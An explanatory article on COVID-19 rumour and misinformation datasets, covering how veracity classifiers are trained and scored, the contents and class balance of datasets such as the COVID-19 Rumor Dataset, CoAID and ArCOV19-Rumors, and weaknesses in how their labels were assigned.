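# COVID-19 rumour datasets as tests of automated veracity classification: contents, label quality and reproducibility

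## What a veracity classifier does and how it is scored

A veracity classifier is a computer program that takes the text of a claim and labels it true, false or unverified. During 2020 and 2021, researchers collected thousands of claims about COVID-19 from news sites and social media, labelled them, and used them to train and test classifiers. *A COVID-19 Rumor Dataset* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such collection of 6,834 claims, which later studies have reused and audited. A classifier's score on a collection is a single number whose meaning depends on what the labels stand for, how the researchers ran the test and which formula they used.

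### Rumours

A rumour is a circulating claim that was unverified when it was posted. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2018) adopted this definition in their survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, and noted that it agrees with the major dictionaries and with social science going back to the 1940s. A rumour can therefore turn out to be true. In November 2014, a rumour that the Museum of Fine Arts in Bern would accept a collection of modernist art kept by the son of a Nazi-era dealer proved true. That same month, people queued at a Toronto venue because of a false rumour that the singer Prince would play a secret show there.

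Some researchers use "rumour" for falsehoods only, which the survey treats as a plain error. This usage persisted into the pandemic; for example, *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* defines rumours as reports that spread false information. A collection built on this definition contains no true claims, so researchers cannot use it alone to train a program to tell true claims from false ones. In other datasets, the word is stretched to cover any claim collected, doubtful or not.

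### Four tasks with similar names

Rumour detection means identifying the posts in a stream that report something still unconfirmed. Each post is labelled "rumour" or "non-rumour", and a rumour may still prove true. Some papers, however, use the term "rumour detection" for sorting claims into true and false.

That second job is veracity classification, which labels a claim true, false or unverified. The input varies. RumourEval, a competition for such programs held in 2017 and 2019, had two versions of the task in 2017. According to *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018), entrants in the closed version could use only a tweet and the discussion below it, while those in the open version could also use background material. Five teams entered the closed version and one entered the open version.

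Stance classification labels each reply as support, deny, comment or query, according to the attitude it expresses towards the claim. These labels don't establish whether the claim is true. Gorrell and colleagues give an example from the siege of a Sydney café in December 2014, when a tweet reported that ISIS flags remained on display. The reply "not ISIS flags" counts as a denial, and a reply asking how the writer knew counts as a query.

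Stance can still be a clue to veracity, but its value depends on timing. The survey by Zubiaga and colleagues reports a 2010 analysis by Mendoza and colleagues of seven true and seven false rumours. Over 95% of the tweets about the true rumours affirmed them, while 38% of the tweets about the false ones were denials. That analysis covered each rumour's whole life, including the period after the facts came out. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) looked separately at the period before resolution and found that users tended to support every unverified rumour, true or false. Stance is therefore least informative before a rumour is resolved, which is when an automatic verdict would be most useful.

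The fourth task is checking a claim against evidence. A program retrieves relevant documents, then decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system often does not assess the evidence itself. They also warn that a program that uses no evidence and relies on a claim's surface patterns will miss well-written misinformation.

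A dataset can combine the two approaches. Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022) built *PHEMEPlus* by attaching web articles to Twitter rumours, and found that the articles improved veracity classification. They kept only articles that Google had indexed by the day of the tweet, because a later debunking would have given the program an answer that nobody had at the time.

### Where the three labels come from

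An earlier dataset, PHEME, also used the labels true, false and unverified. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues presented this collection of Twitter threads in a 2015 paper. It covers nine news events from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. For the large events, the researchers gathered tweets as the news unfolded and kept those with many retweets, using a threshold of up to 100. Journalists who had followed the events then marked each remaining tweet as a rumour or not and grouped the rumours into stories. Once a consensus on the facts had emerged, they labelled each story true, false or unverified and, where they could, marked the tweet that had settled whether it was true.

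The annotated PHEME sample had 330 threads in 140 stories. Of the threads, 159 were true, 68 false and 103 unverified. The median time to resolution was about two hours for true rumours and more than fourteen for false ones. "Unverified" here means that professionals looking back could not find a reliable resolution, a stricter condition than doubt at the time. Whether the label means the same in the COVID-19 datasets is disputed.

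The value of these labels depends partly on the journalists who assigned them. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) presented an extended PHEME with 2,402 rumours. To gauge how difficult the labelling was, one of the three researchers, who had no journalistic training, labelled the rumour stories from the five largest events. These labels matched the journalists' in only 60–65% of cases. Paid online workers tend to rate events as true. *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (Buntain and Golbeck, 2017) compared PHEME with CREDBANK, a collection of over a thousand news events, each rated by thirty such workers. The majority rating was "Certainly Accurate" for more than 95% of the events. Only one event was rated inaccurate by a majority, the rumoured death of a college football player who was himself tweeting about the rumour.

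Fact-checking sites often use finer scales, with verdicts such as "mostly true" or "half true", but researchers usually collapse these into the same two or three labels. RumourEval used the three-way scheme. Researchers still use PHEME; for example, *ISBC* (2026), a paper on numerical representations of text, takes veracity labels from five PHEME events.

Demand for labelled claims grew very quickly in early 2020. In mid-February the World Health Organization described an "infodemic" accompanying the virus. The Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020) reports that the number of English-language fact-checks about COVID-19 rose by more than 900% from January to March. It adds that misinformation had almost certainly grown faster, because fact-checkers could not look at everything. This shortfall was a reason to automate, and the published fact-checks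 gave researchers ready-made verdicts. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues list many COVID-19 datasets from that year, but object that data on one topic is not enough to train a classifier that works on others.

### Training and testing

A supervised classifier is a program trained on labelled examples. It first turns each text into numbers. Older systems do this by counting words, and many later ones use a neural network, such as BERT, pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. The classifier then computes a label from these numbers. During training, the classifier repeatedly compares its labels with those assigned by people and adjusts its internal values to reduce the error across all the training examples.

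A program can reach a near-perfect score on its training examples by storing them. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and use it only for scoring. They often set aside a third portion, the development set, for choosing between versions of the program. The RumourEval 2017 data had 272 threads for training, 25 for development and 28 for testing.

With 28 test threads, one lucky answer raises accuracy by more than three percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. Cheng and colleagues used the five-fold form, which divides the dataset into five equal parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been the test set once, and the five scores are averaged. With 6,834 claims, each round trains on about 5,467 and tests on about 1,367.

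The way researchers split the data into training and test sets greatly affects the score. PHEME contains several tweets about a rumour that Vladimir Putin faced a palace coup in March 2015. If a random split puts two of them in the training set and a third in the test set, the classifier can label the third correctly by matching it to the other two. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test examples reaches the classifier during training and inflates its score. Kochkina and colleagues avoided it by testing on one whole event at a time and training on all the others.

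That test is closer to real use, where the next rumour concerns something new. It is also harder, partly because the events differ so much. In the Sydney siege 382 of 522 rumour threads were true, whereas in the Ferguson unrest 266 of 284 were unverified. A dataset that covers only the pandemic has no other events to leave out. An in-dataset test, which takes its training and test claims from the same collection, measures how well a program does on more claims of the same kind. To measure how well it does on other kinds, researchers need a cross-dataset test, training on one collection and testing on another.

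### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims that received the right label. The other common scores start from one class at a time. For a class *c*, say "false", let TP be the number of false claims that the program labelled false, FP the number of other claims that it labelled false, and FN the number of false claims to which it gave some other label. Then

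$$P_c=\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c},\qquad R_c=\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c},\qquad F1_c=\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}=\frac{2TP_c}{2TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

Precision, *P*, answers how far to trust the label "false" when the program gives it. Recall, *R*, is the share of false claims that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes:

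$$\text{macro F1}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(F1_{\text{true}}+F1_{\text{false}}+F1_{\text{unverified}}\right)$$

A class with a hundred claims thus counts as much as a class with three thousand.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two annotators after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=\sum_c a_c b_c$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and *a* and *b* are the shares that each put in class *c*. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers mostly use kappa to judge labels, but it can also score a classifier that takes the place of one annotator.

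### A worked example

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset shows why the choice between accuracy and average F1 matters. Of its 6,834 claims, *Fine-Tuning BERT Models to Classify Misinformation on Garlic and COVID-19 on Twitter* gives 1,699 as true and 3,581 as false, which leaves 1,554 unverified. A program that ignores the text and always answers "false" would be right 3,581 times, an accuracy of 52.4%. Its recall for the false class would be 1 and its precision 0.524, giving an F1 of 0.69. It would get no true or unverified claims right, so its F1 would be zero for both of those classes and would average 0.23 across all three.

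We can compare two other imaginary programs. The first assigns labels at random, in the same proportions as the dataset. The second uses the text, labels half the items in each class correctly, and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels.

| Program | Accuracy | F1 true | F1 false | F1 unverified | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 52.4% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
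| Random, in proportion | 38.8% | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Half of each class right | 50.0% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The first program has the highest accuracy, although it has no ability to judge veracity. The third clearly has the best macro F1 and kappa. Random guessing reaches a macro F1 of 0.33 in the table, so a three-class program has to beat that figure, not just 0.23, to show any ability.

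The random row also applies to agreement between annotators. Two annotators who each used the labels in the dataset's proportions would agree on 38.8% of the claims by chance. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.67.

The best veracity entries in the closed version of RumourEval 2017 had an accuracy of 0.536, or 15 of the 28 test threads correct. Twelve of the threads were false, so a classifier that always answered "false" would have got only three fewer right.

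Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that two different formulas share the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other first averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. The formulas give the same result for the always-false program, so a paper's score for that baseline doesn't show which one it used. Papers often omit the formula too. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from language-processing competitions and found a formula for the metric in only 23.8% of them.

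Macro F1 also changes with the make-up of the test set, because precision depends on how common each class is. On a test set with equal numbers of true, false and unverified claims, the always-false program's macro F1 drops from 0.23 to 0.17. If the researchers discard the unverified claims and keep the 5,280 others, the same program has an accuracy of 67.8% and a macro F1 of 0.40. Two-class and three-class scores from the same dataset are therefore not directly comparable. Opitz recommends reporting more than one number and, when there are few classes, the recall for each.

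## What the COVID-19 rumour datasets contain

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset contains 4,129 claims from news websites and 2,705 from Twitter. Cheng and colleagues gathered the two sets with different programs, and some fields have a different meaning in each. Other groups built their own COVID-19 datasets, some under nearly identical names, but these contain other kinds of text, use other labels and have very different proportions of false claims.

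### Records in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset

Each record is a sentence or a tweet with one veracity label. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the labels with a true claim, "Wuhan has been quarantined", and a false one, "Drinking bleach can cure coronavirus". The news claims also include remarks by public figures and routine updates on the outbreak.

The dataset also contains people's reactions to the claims, each with a stance label. There are 32,750 reactions in the news half, about 8 per claim, and 34,847 in the Twitter half, about 13 per claim. A reaction to a tweet is a reply or a retweet with a comment. For a news claim, it is another web page that repeats or discusses the claim, including pages that debunk it. The earliest page counts as the claim's origin.

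Three of the fields measure different things in the two halves:

| Field | News claims | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Number of websites found through Google that repeat the whole claim | Replies, retweets and likes added together |
| Stance | Attitude of the page's author or editor | Attitude of the person replying or retweeting |
| Sentiment | Whether the news is good or bad | Emotion the tweet expresses |

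Sentiment has five grades, from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). The grade for a news claim depends on what it reports. Claims about new infections are usually negative and those about deaths very negative, while prevention tips are positive and vaccine breakthroughs very positive, even if the report is made up. The grade for a tweet depends on its emotion, so a calmly worded tweet about deaths could be graded neutral while a news sentence about the same deaths is graded very negative.

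Most of the stance labels are "support" or "comment", so there are few denials to use as a clue to falsehood. "Comment" also covers replies that accept one part of a claim and deny another. "Support" is loosely defined too. One example that Cheng and colleagues give is a reply thanking someone for "tremendous work", which shows approval of a person but not necessarily belief in a claim.

Cheng and colleagues treated the popularity of rumours as a time series and estimated its Hurst exponent, which measures how long past levels continue to influence later ones. A value above 0.5 indicates long memory. They found 0.97 for Twitter and 0.79 for news, and concluded that past trends influence popularity more strongly on Twitter. But the Twitter series counts likes and replies while the news series counts websites, so part of the difference may come from the measure and not the platform.

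The reactions in the dataset don't include replies to replies, because Twitter's policies kept the researchers from collecting them. This limits the dataset's use for studying how a rumour spreads from person to person.

### How the two crawlers worked

The Twitter crawler, a program that downloads posts automatically, looked for tweets with tags such as "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "COVID". The researchers also followed the official accounts of news organisations, including ABC News, Reuters, CNN and BBC News. They saved the text and date of each tweet under an identifier of their own and removed duplicates. For each tweet, the crawler then saved the numbers of replies, retweets and likes, and the text of the replies, in a separate file.

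For the news half, the researchers selected news reports and searched Google for copies. They captured the results pages with mitmproxy, a program that records traffic between a browser and the web, and the crawler extracted the addresses and dates of the pages that repeated each claim. One file holds all the news claims, and each claim has its own file listing the websites that repeated it. A news claim's measured popularity therefore depends on what Google returned.

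Cheng and colleagues define rumours as statements whose truth is not currently known, but they do not describe checking whether a tweet's claim was in doubt when it was posted. An ordinary update from a broadcaster's account could therefore enter the dataset as a rumour labelled "true".

Most of the material comes from the first three months of 2020, according to the paper's monthly figures, which count reactions rather than claims. In the news half, 3,164 reactions date from January, 5,413 from February and 15,310 from March, together 73% of the total. Another 1,895 are from April, and the remaining 6,968 fall under "others", which may include undated pages, since not every website gives a date. In the Twitter half, 96% of reactions date from January to March, although the monthly figures add up to slightly more than the total given elsewhere in the paper. A classifier trained on this dataset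 is therefore trained mainly on the language of the first wave, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available.

### Where other datasets get their true claims

Fact-checkers mostly investigate doubtful claims, so researchers who copy their verdicts get many false claims and few true ones. For the Arabic dataset *ArCOV19-Rumors*, Haouari, Hasanain and colleagues (2020) collected 113 false claims but only 18 true ones from two fact-checking sites, Fatabyyano and Misbar. They added 31 true claims, some from tweets by the World Health Organization, UN agencies and Arab health ministries, and others translated from English-language fact-checking sites. After dropping unsuitable claims, they kept 95 false and 43 true.

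They then searched an existing collection of about a million Arabic tweets for each claim, trying different keywords by hand. For the claim that Donald Trump had suggested injecting disinfectants, for example, they searched for two Arabic words for "disinfectants" together with Trump's name or "US president". More than half of the tweets they retrieved were irrelevant. The final dataset has 9,414 tweets about the 138 claims. Only 45 of the claims concern health, and the others are about society, politics, religion, entertainment and sport.

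Cui and Lee (2020) used separate sources for the true and false articles in *CoAID*. They found 204 false articles through six fact-checking sites and took 3,565 true ones from nine outlets that they considered reliable, such as the Mayo Clinic, WebMD and the World Health Organization. CoAID also has 454 true and 28 false claims of one or two sentences. True items outnumber false ones among the articles and claims because health sites publish so much. Most of the social media posts in CoAID, all of which fact-checkers had examined, are false (650, compared with 42 true).

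The Chinese dataset "infodemic 2019" shows how far researchers can reshape a class balance. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Combating the Infodemic*, started with 797 records from the microblogging service Weibo and from Jiaozhen, a rumour-checking app inside the messaging service WeChat. Of these, 600 were false, 128 questionable and 69 true. A program that always answered "false" would have been right 75% of the time, so the researchers made four changes to bring the classes closer together:

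1. They relabelled every claim that was only weakly related to health, such as reports about local measures or individual patients, as "questionable". This moved 351 false and 33 true claims.
2. They revised questionable health claims that were partly or conditionally true, sometimes by writing the missing condition into the text. This moved 34 claims to "true" or "false".
3. They removed 43 near-duplicates, such as lockdown reports that differed only in the name of the city.
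4. They added 301 true statements from official handbooks and web pages about prevention and treatment.

The final dataset has 435 questionable, 281 false and 339 true records. At least 341 of the questionable records originally had a definite verdict and were relabelled, and nearly nine in ten of the true records are official advice that the researchers added. A program's score on this dataset therefore partly measures whether it can distinguish health topics from other news, and the wording of official advice from that of rumours. Users can undo the relabelling because the released file also includes the original labels.

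*COVID-19 RUMOR*, a Brazilian Portuguese collection unrelated to the similarly named COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, has almost no true material. It combines 951 rumours from the debunking site boatos.org, 261 rumours and 3 non-rumours from the newspaper O Globo, and 79 rumours and 5 non-rumours from the Ministry of Health. A program that called everything a rumour would be 99.4% accurate. Researchers could still combine its rumours with other material.

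Researchers can also label a sample of ordinary tweets instead of using fact-checks. Janssens, Schetgen and colleagues (2022), in *COVID19 Rumor Detection*, collected tweets with seven hashtags, among them #CoronaOutbreak and #SARSCoV2, between 12 February and 15 June 2020. Of their 4,612 tweets, 485 were rumours. This mixture is closer to what a program monitoring a hashtag would process.

CMU-MisCOV19 is another tweet dataset, with 4,573 tweets in 17 categories. *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling* (Yoo and KhudaBukhsh, 2023) reduced the categories to two, with 615 tweets containing misinformation and 2,853 without. The original text does not seem to be public. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) did not run a keyword test on this dataset, and it skipped datasets that consisted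 only of tweet identifiers. The guide also lists FibVID, a collection of 1,353 claims in English.

| Dataset | Language | Platform | Unit of text | Labels | Size | Class balance | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset | English | News and fact-checking sites, Twitter | Sentence or tweet | True, false, unverified | 6,834 claims | 25% true, 52% false, 23% unverified | Text, labels, reactions |
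| CoAID | English | Health and fact-checking sites, five social platforms | Article, short claim or post title | True, false | 4,251 articles and claims, 692 posts | 95% true without the posts, 82% with them | Article text, titles, links, tweet identifiers |
| ArCOV19-Rumors | Arabic | Twitter | Claim and tweet | True, false; also "other" for tweets | 138 claims, 9,414 tweets | Claims 69% false; tweets 19% true, 19% false, 62% other | Claims, labelled tweets, retweets and reply threads |
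| Janssens and colleagues | Not stated (English hashtags) | Twitter | Tweet | Rumour, non-rumour | 4,612 tweets | 11% rumours | Text, labels, metadata |
| infodemic 2019 | Chinese | Weibo, WeChat, official handbooks | Short statement | True, false, questionable | 1,055 records | 32% true, 27% false, 41% questionable | Text, final and original labels |
| *COVID-19 RUMOR* | Brazilian Portuguese | Government, news and debunking sites | Text of the rumour | Rumour, non-rumour | 1,299 texts | 99.4% rumours | Labelled texts in three files |
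| FibVID | English | – | Claim | Includes true and false | 1,353 claims | – | Text, labels |
| CMU-MisCOV19 | English | Twitter | Tweet | 17 categories | 4,573 tweets | 18% misinformation in a two-class version | Probably tweet identifiers only |

### Headlines, summaries and raw tweets

Text length varies across the datasets. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh counted an average of 11 words per item in their portion of CoAID, 20 in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset and 29 in CMU-MisCOV19. Most of the short items make a single assertion, whereas a tweet may contain a joke, a link and more than one opinion.

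A claim written down by a fact-checker or health authority is the easiest input, but its wording may differ from what circulated. For example, CoAID lists "5G mobile networks DO NOT spread COVID-19" as a true claim, but this is a correction, and people who believed the rumour wrote the opposite. CoAID's "Title" field holds the headline of the fact-checking article, and a separate field holds the headline of the article being checked. Entries for social media posts have only the fact-checking headline, so a program that reads it is classifying the fact-checker's words about the post, which may give away the verdict, rather than the post itself.

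ArCOV19-Rumors contains raw tweets labelled "true", "false" or "other". One of its false claims was that China's president had visited a mosque and asked Muslims to pray for relief from the pandemic. A tweet repeating the story was labelled "false", while a tweet explaining that the video of the visit dated from 2016 was labelled "true" because it denied a false claim. A third tweet, which combined the story with a report that China had banned the eating of wild animals, was labelled "other", as were tweets that only gave advice or an opinion. The "other" category contains 5,830 of the 9,414 tweets, so most tweets about a claim neither clearly asserted nor clearly denied it.

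The remaining tweets divide almost evenly into 1,831 true and 1,753 false, even though more than two-thirds of the claims are false. Denials of false claims, which count as true, explain some of the difference, and a program could do well on them by recognising the wording of a denial alone. There are also 26 true or false tweets per claim on average, so a random split would cause the same leakage as in PHEME. In some tweets, the claim appears only in a picture, a video or a linked page. Haouari and colleagues took these into account when labelling, but a classifier that reads only text cannot.

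The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset combines sentences from websites with 2,705 tweets. A single score for the whole dataset could hide a large difference in performance between the two. The score on the tweets alone is the relevant one for anyone who wants to classify tweets.

### What counts as a rumour

Janssens and colleagues stay closest to the definition of a rumour that Zubiaga and colleagues adopted. In their dataset, a tweet is a rumour if its author asserts something that official sources had not confirmed at the time of posting. Questions do not count as rumours, because their authors assert nothing. The labels do not record whether each rumour turned out to be true or false, so nobody can train a veracity classifier on them.

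Cui and Lee quote a similar definition, then use "rumor" and "myth" to mean a false claim when describing their own data. Luo and colleagues list "rumor" as one of four kinds of false record, along with fake news, false general knowledge and false scientific knowledge. Their example of a rumor is a report that customers in Greece's reopened red-light district could stay for only 15 minutes.

These differences matter when someone merges datasets. Suppose a tweet reports a city's lockdown a day before the government announces it. The tweet is a rumour under the rules of Janssens and colleagues, but not in a dataset that uses the word only for falsehoods. A program trained on both datasets would receive contradictory labels for the same kind of text.

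Some datasets also leave out the claims that were hardest to settle. Haouari and colleagues removed "Bats are the source of COVID-19" from ArCOV19-Rumors because there was no clear evidence either way, and "Pets do not catch COVID-19" because the verdict changed during the months the dataset covers. The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has a label for unsettled claims, so a three-class score on it, unlike a score on ArCOV19-Rumors, includes performance on such claims.

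### Counting the records

The size of a dataset depends on what is counted. Thibault and colleagues list CoAID as having 301,177 entries, which is the sum of its 4,251 articles and claims, 926 posts (counted before duplicates were removed), and 296,000 tweets and replies. The tweets and replies are reactions to a much smaller number of stories, so a classifier trained on all 300,000 entries is trained on only a few thousand different claims.

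The proportion of false items in CoAID varies just as much. In the original paper, 5% of the articles and claims are false. *Natural Language Inference with Self-Attention for Veracity Assessment of Pandemic Claims* (2022) lists 953 false and 4,532 true claims, or 17% false. The version that Yoo and KhudaBukhsh used had 1,723 items with misinformation and 590 without, or 74% false. A program that always answered "true" would have an accuracy of 95%, 83% or 26%, depending on the version.

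Dataset sizes also vary between copies. Complex Data Lab's *Misinfo_Datasets*, which combines many of these datasets in one download, has about 2,830 rows for FibVID, twice the number of claims given in the guide. Its copy of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has about 7,180 rows rather than 6,834.

Several datasets also draw on the same fact-checkers, so a claim can appear in more than one dataset. Cheng and colleagues, Cui and Lee, and Haouari and colleagues all used PolitiFact, for example. Anyone who trains on one dataset and tests on another should first look for claims that appear in both. *Natural Language Inference with Self-Attention for Veracity Assessment of Pandemic Claims* combined several sources into a set of 20,689 claims, then used a search program to find and remove duplicates.

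The datasets also differ in what users can download. The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset and the set by Janssens and colleagues include the text of the tweets. Cui and Lee released only tweet identifiers, as Twitter's terms required, so users have to fetch the tweets themselves and cannot recover any that have since disappeared.

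## How the true and false labels were assigned

Some of the labels in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset come from professional fact-checkers. Cheng and colleagues, who built the dataset, decided others themselves with the help of a search engine. They describe both methods, but none of the data fields they list shows which method produced a given label, so anyone who wants to keep only the professional verdicts would have to trace the claims again.

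### From a claim to a label

For a claim from a fact-checking site such as Snopes, PolitiFact or Boomlive, the researchers copied the site's verdict. If a claim appeared on several sites, they took a vote and used the most common verdict. For a claim from social media, they followed three steps:

1. They searched the web to see whether an authoritative site had dealt with a similar case.
2. They applied common sense. Their example is "drinking bleach can cure coronavirus", which they call a false statement.
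3. If the claim appeared only on social media and did not violate common sense, they labelled it unverified.

Copying a verdict can require judgement. PolitiFact has six grades, including "half true", but the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has no label for a half-true claim, and Cheng and colleagues give no rule for converting one. Such verdicts are fairly common. In *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) collected 10,610 tweets that had started COVID-19 rumours and matched them to verdicts from PolitiFact, Snopes and Truth or Fiction. They converted the verdicts to a five-point scale and labelled the middle grade "mixed", which applied to 1,883 tweets, or 18%. With only true, false and unverified to choose from, two careful labellers could easily put the same mixed claim in different classes. The voting rule also has a gap, because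 two sites that disagree produce a tie.

The search for a "similar case" relies heavily on the labeller's judgement. Searches for "5G spreads COVID-19" and "5G does not spread COVID-19" will probably return many of the same fact-checks, so the labeller has to copy the verdict for one claim and reverse it for the other. Solovev and Pröllochs gave an explicit rule for matching. They looked for replies that linked to a fact-check, used a language model to compare the original tweet's meaning with the fact-check's headline, and discarded the tweet if the similarity score was below 0.4. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, although a tweet that denies a rumour may resemble the headline as closely as one that spreads it.

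Common sense can lead labellers to reject true reports that sound invented and miss false ones that sound ordinary. Haouari and colleagues list as true the claim that Donald Trump suggested injecting disinfectants as a treatment, which a labeller going by plausibility might have rejected. Luo and colleagues cite a fake news report, taken from the Chinese rumour-checking app Jiaozhen, that Wuhan's coronavirus hospital would be relocated. Moving a hospital doesn't violate common sense, so if the labellers had found no fact-check, they would have labelled this report "unverified" at their third step.

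A classifier that scores well on these common-sense labels has learned to predict what the labellers found implausible, which only partly overlaps with what is false.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many labels each step produced. Tweets make up 40% of the claims, so the social-media steps may have produced a large share of the labels. The researchers labelled the news claims partly by common sense too, relying on "authoritative websites and shared common knowledge".

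### Five judges and no agreement figure

The researchers went over their labels more than three times. They picked small groups of records at random, and five judges labelled them separately. The judges then compared their answers and discussed the labelling standard until they agreed on each example. After this training, the researchers started again and revised the labels.

The training probably made the labels more consistent, but the paper gives no agreement statistic for veracity. Judges who talk until they agree always end up in full agreement, so the useful figure is how often they agreed before the discussion. The researchers could have used the separate judgements to calculate Cohen's kappa for each of the ten pairs among the five judges.

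Cheng and colleagues could also have checked the labels after the revision. If a new annotator had relabelled a random tenth of the claims, 683 in all, and agreed with 80% of the existing labels, the margin of error on that figure would have been about three percentage points. They did compare their sentiment labels with the output of two programs, flair and MonkeyLearn, but they describe no similar comparison for veracity.

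The team was small for the amount of labelling. Four of the paper's nine authors are credited with data collection and labelling. Each of the 6,834 claims needed a veracity label and a sentiment label, and each of the 67,597 reactions needed a stance label, for a total of more than 81,000 labels. If those four did all the work, they assigned an average of about 20,000 labels each in the first pass.

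Thibault and colleagues, in their 2025 guide, list the dataset's labelling approach as "human expert". They use this term for small groups of non-partisan professionals who verify information by hand and often publish the results on sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes. The description fits the copied verdicts but not the labels based on a web search and common sense, because the dataset's builders assigned those themselves. Cheng and colleagues mention no journalists, doctors or professional fact-checkers among the five judges, and most of the affiliations in their paper are departments of electrical engineering, computer science or automation.

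This listing may stem from the paper's introduction, where Cheng and colleagues write that the veracity labels came from fact-checking websites. They explain the common-sense step only later. A user who relies on the introduction or the guide will overestimate how much of the labelling professionals did.

The distinction could matter a great deal, because a researcher without journalistic training matched the journalists' labels in only 60–65% of cases for PHEME, the earlier collection of Twitter rumours. Those rumours concerned breaking news and were much harder to judge than a claim about drinking bleach. The PHEME figure therefore doesn't give an error rate for the COVID-19 dataset, but it is a good reason to measure one.

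### Testing the definition of "true"

The paper's table of labels defines a true claim as "logical and describing the facts" and a false claim as one that is "made up, or contains false information". A false claim can also be logical, so the label depends mainly on whether the claim describes the facts. For some claims, this question has no single answer.

The truth of "Wuhan has been quarantined", Cheng and colleagues' example of a true claim, depends on the date. The city's lockdown lasted from 23 January to 8 April 2020, so the claim was false on 20 January, true in February and out of date by the middle of April. The definition of "true" doesn't specify whether the labeller should judge a claim as of the date of posting, collection or labelling.

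Other claims are true only under certain conditions. Luo and colleagues give the example "The N95 mask needs to be changed every 4 h", which Jiaozhen classed as conditionally true. It may be true for only some wearers. Luo and colleagues sometimes added the missing condition to a claim before relabelling it. Cheng and colleagues describe no such step, so their labellers would have had to imagine a typical case.

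A claim can also be partly true. Another of Jiaozhen's examples is that a virus can stick to hair, so people need to wash their hair when they get home. The app accepted part of this and rated the whole claim "questionable". Luo and colleagues relabelled partly true health claims as "false" because they considered a partial truth deceptive. Under the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset's definitions, a labeller who thinks the advice is wrong would choose "false". One who treats advice as neither true nor false would judge only the statement about the virus and could choose "true".

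The news half includes remarks by public figures, and the correct label for these can depend on whether the record names the speaker. The report that Trump suggested injecting disinfectants is true as an account of what he said, but the medical idea in it is false. A record that contains only the suggestion should therefore be labelled "false".

### How other researchers assigned labels

For ArCOV19-Rumors, Haouari and colleagues first collected claims with known verdicts, then labelled each tweet according to whether it repeated the claim, denied it or did neither. The second step requires careful reading but no medical knowledge. They also dropped claims that were too general, such as one that many Arab countries had taken security measures against people who refused to quarantine.

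One of the researchers labelled all the tweets, and a second annotator relabelled a random 10%. They agreed on whether a tweet was relevant to the claim in 87% of cases, and on its stance in 80%. Haouari and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the images, videos and links that the annotators also had to interpret.

These figures include agreement by chance, which is high because about 62% of the tweets are labelled "other". If both annotators assigned labels in the same proportions as the dataset, they would agree by chance on 46–53% of tweets, depending on how many of the remaining tweets repeat a claim and how many deny it. Agreement of 80% would then correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.58 to 0.63.

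This method also spreads any error in a claim's verdict to its tweets. Each claim has an average of 26 tweets labelled true or false, so one wrong verdict would typically produce 26 wrong labels, but correcting the verdict would fix all of them.

Janssens and colleagues had two annotators label their tweets independently as "rumour" or "non-rumour". The annotators consulted BBC News and Reuters to check whether official sources had confirmed the information when the tweet appeared. They then reviewed the tweets they disagreed on and settled on a final label. This procedure could make information look unconfirmed if a local authority had announced it but neither outlet had reported it.

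The dataset's description does not report agreement between annotators. A plain percentage would not have been very informative, because only 11% of the tweets are rumours. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 81% of the time.

For "infodemic 2019", Luo and colleagues compared their final labels with the opinions of three healthcare workers, who independently sorted all 1,055 records into true, false and questionable without looking anything up. The workers' majority opinion matched 394 of the 435 questionable labels, 259 of the 281 false ones and 330 of the 339 true ones. Overall agreement was 93%. Assuming that the majority opinions had about the same class proportions as the labels, kappa is about 0.90.

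This is the highest agreement in the group, but agreement was easy to reach. The researchers had already moved reports that a healthcare worker could not judge, such as those about local lockdowns, into the "questionable" class, and healthcare workers who could not look anything up would naturally put them there too. The result shows that the labels match what a healthcare worker can tell from the text, but not that "questionable" reports were really in doubt. The original checkers had given many of those reports a definite verdict.

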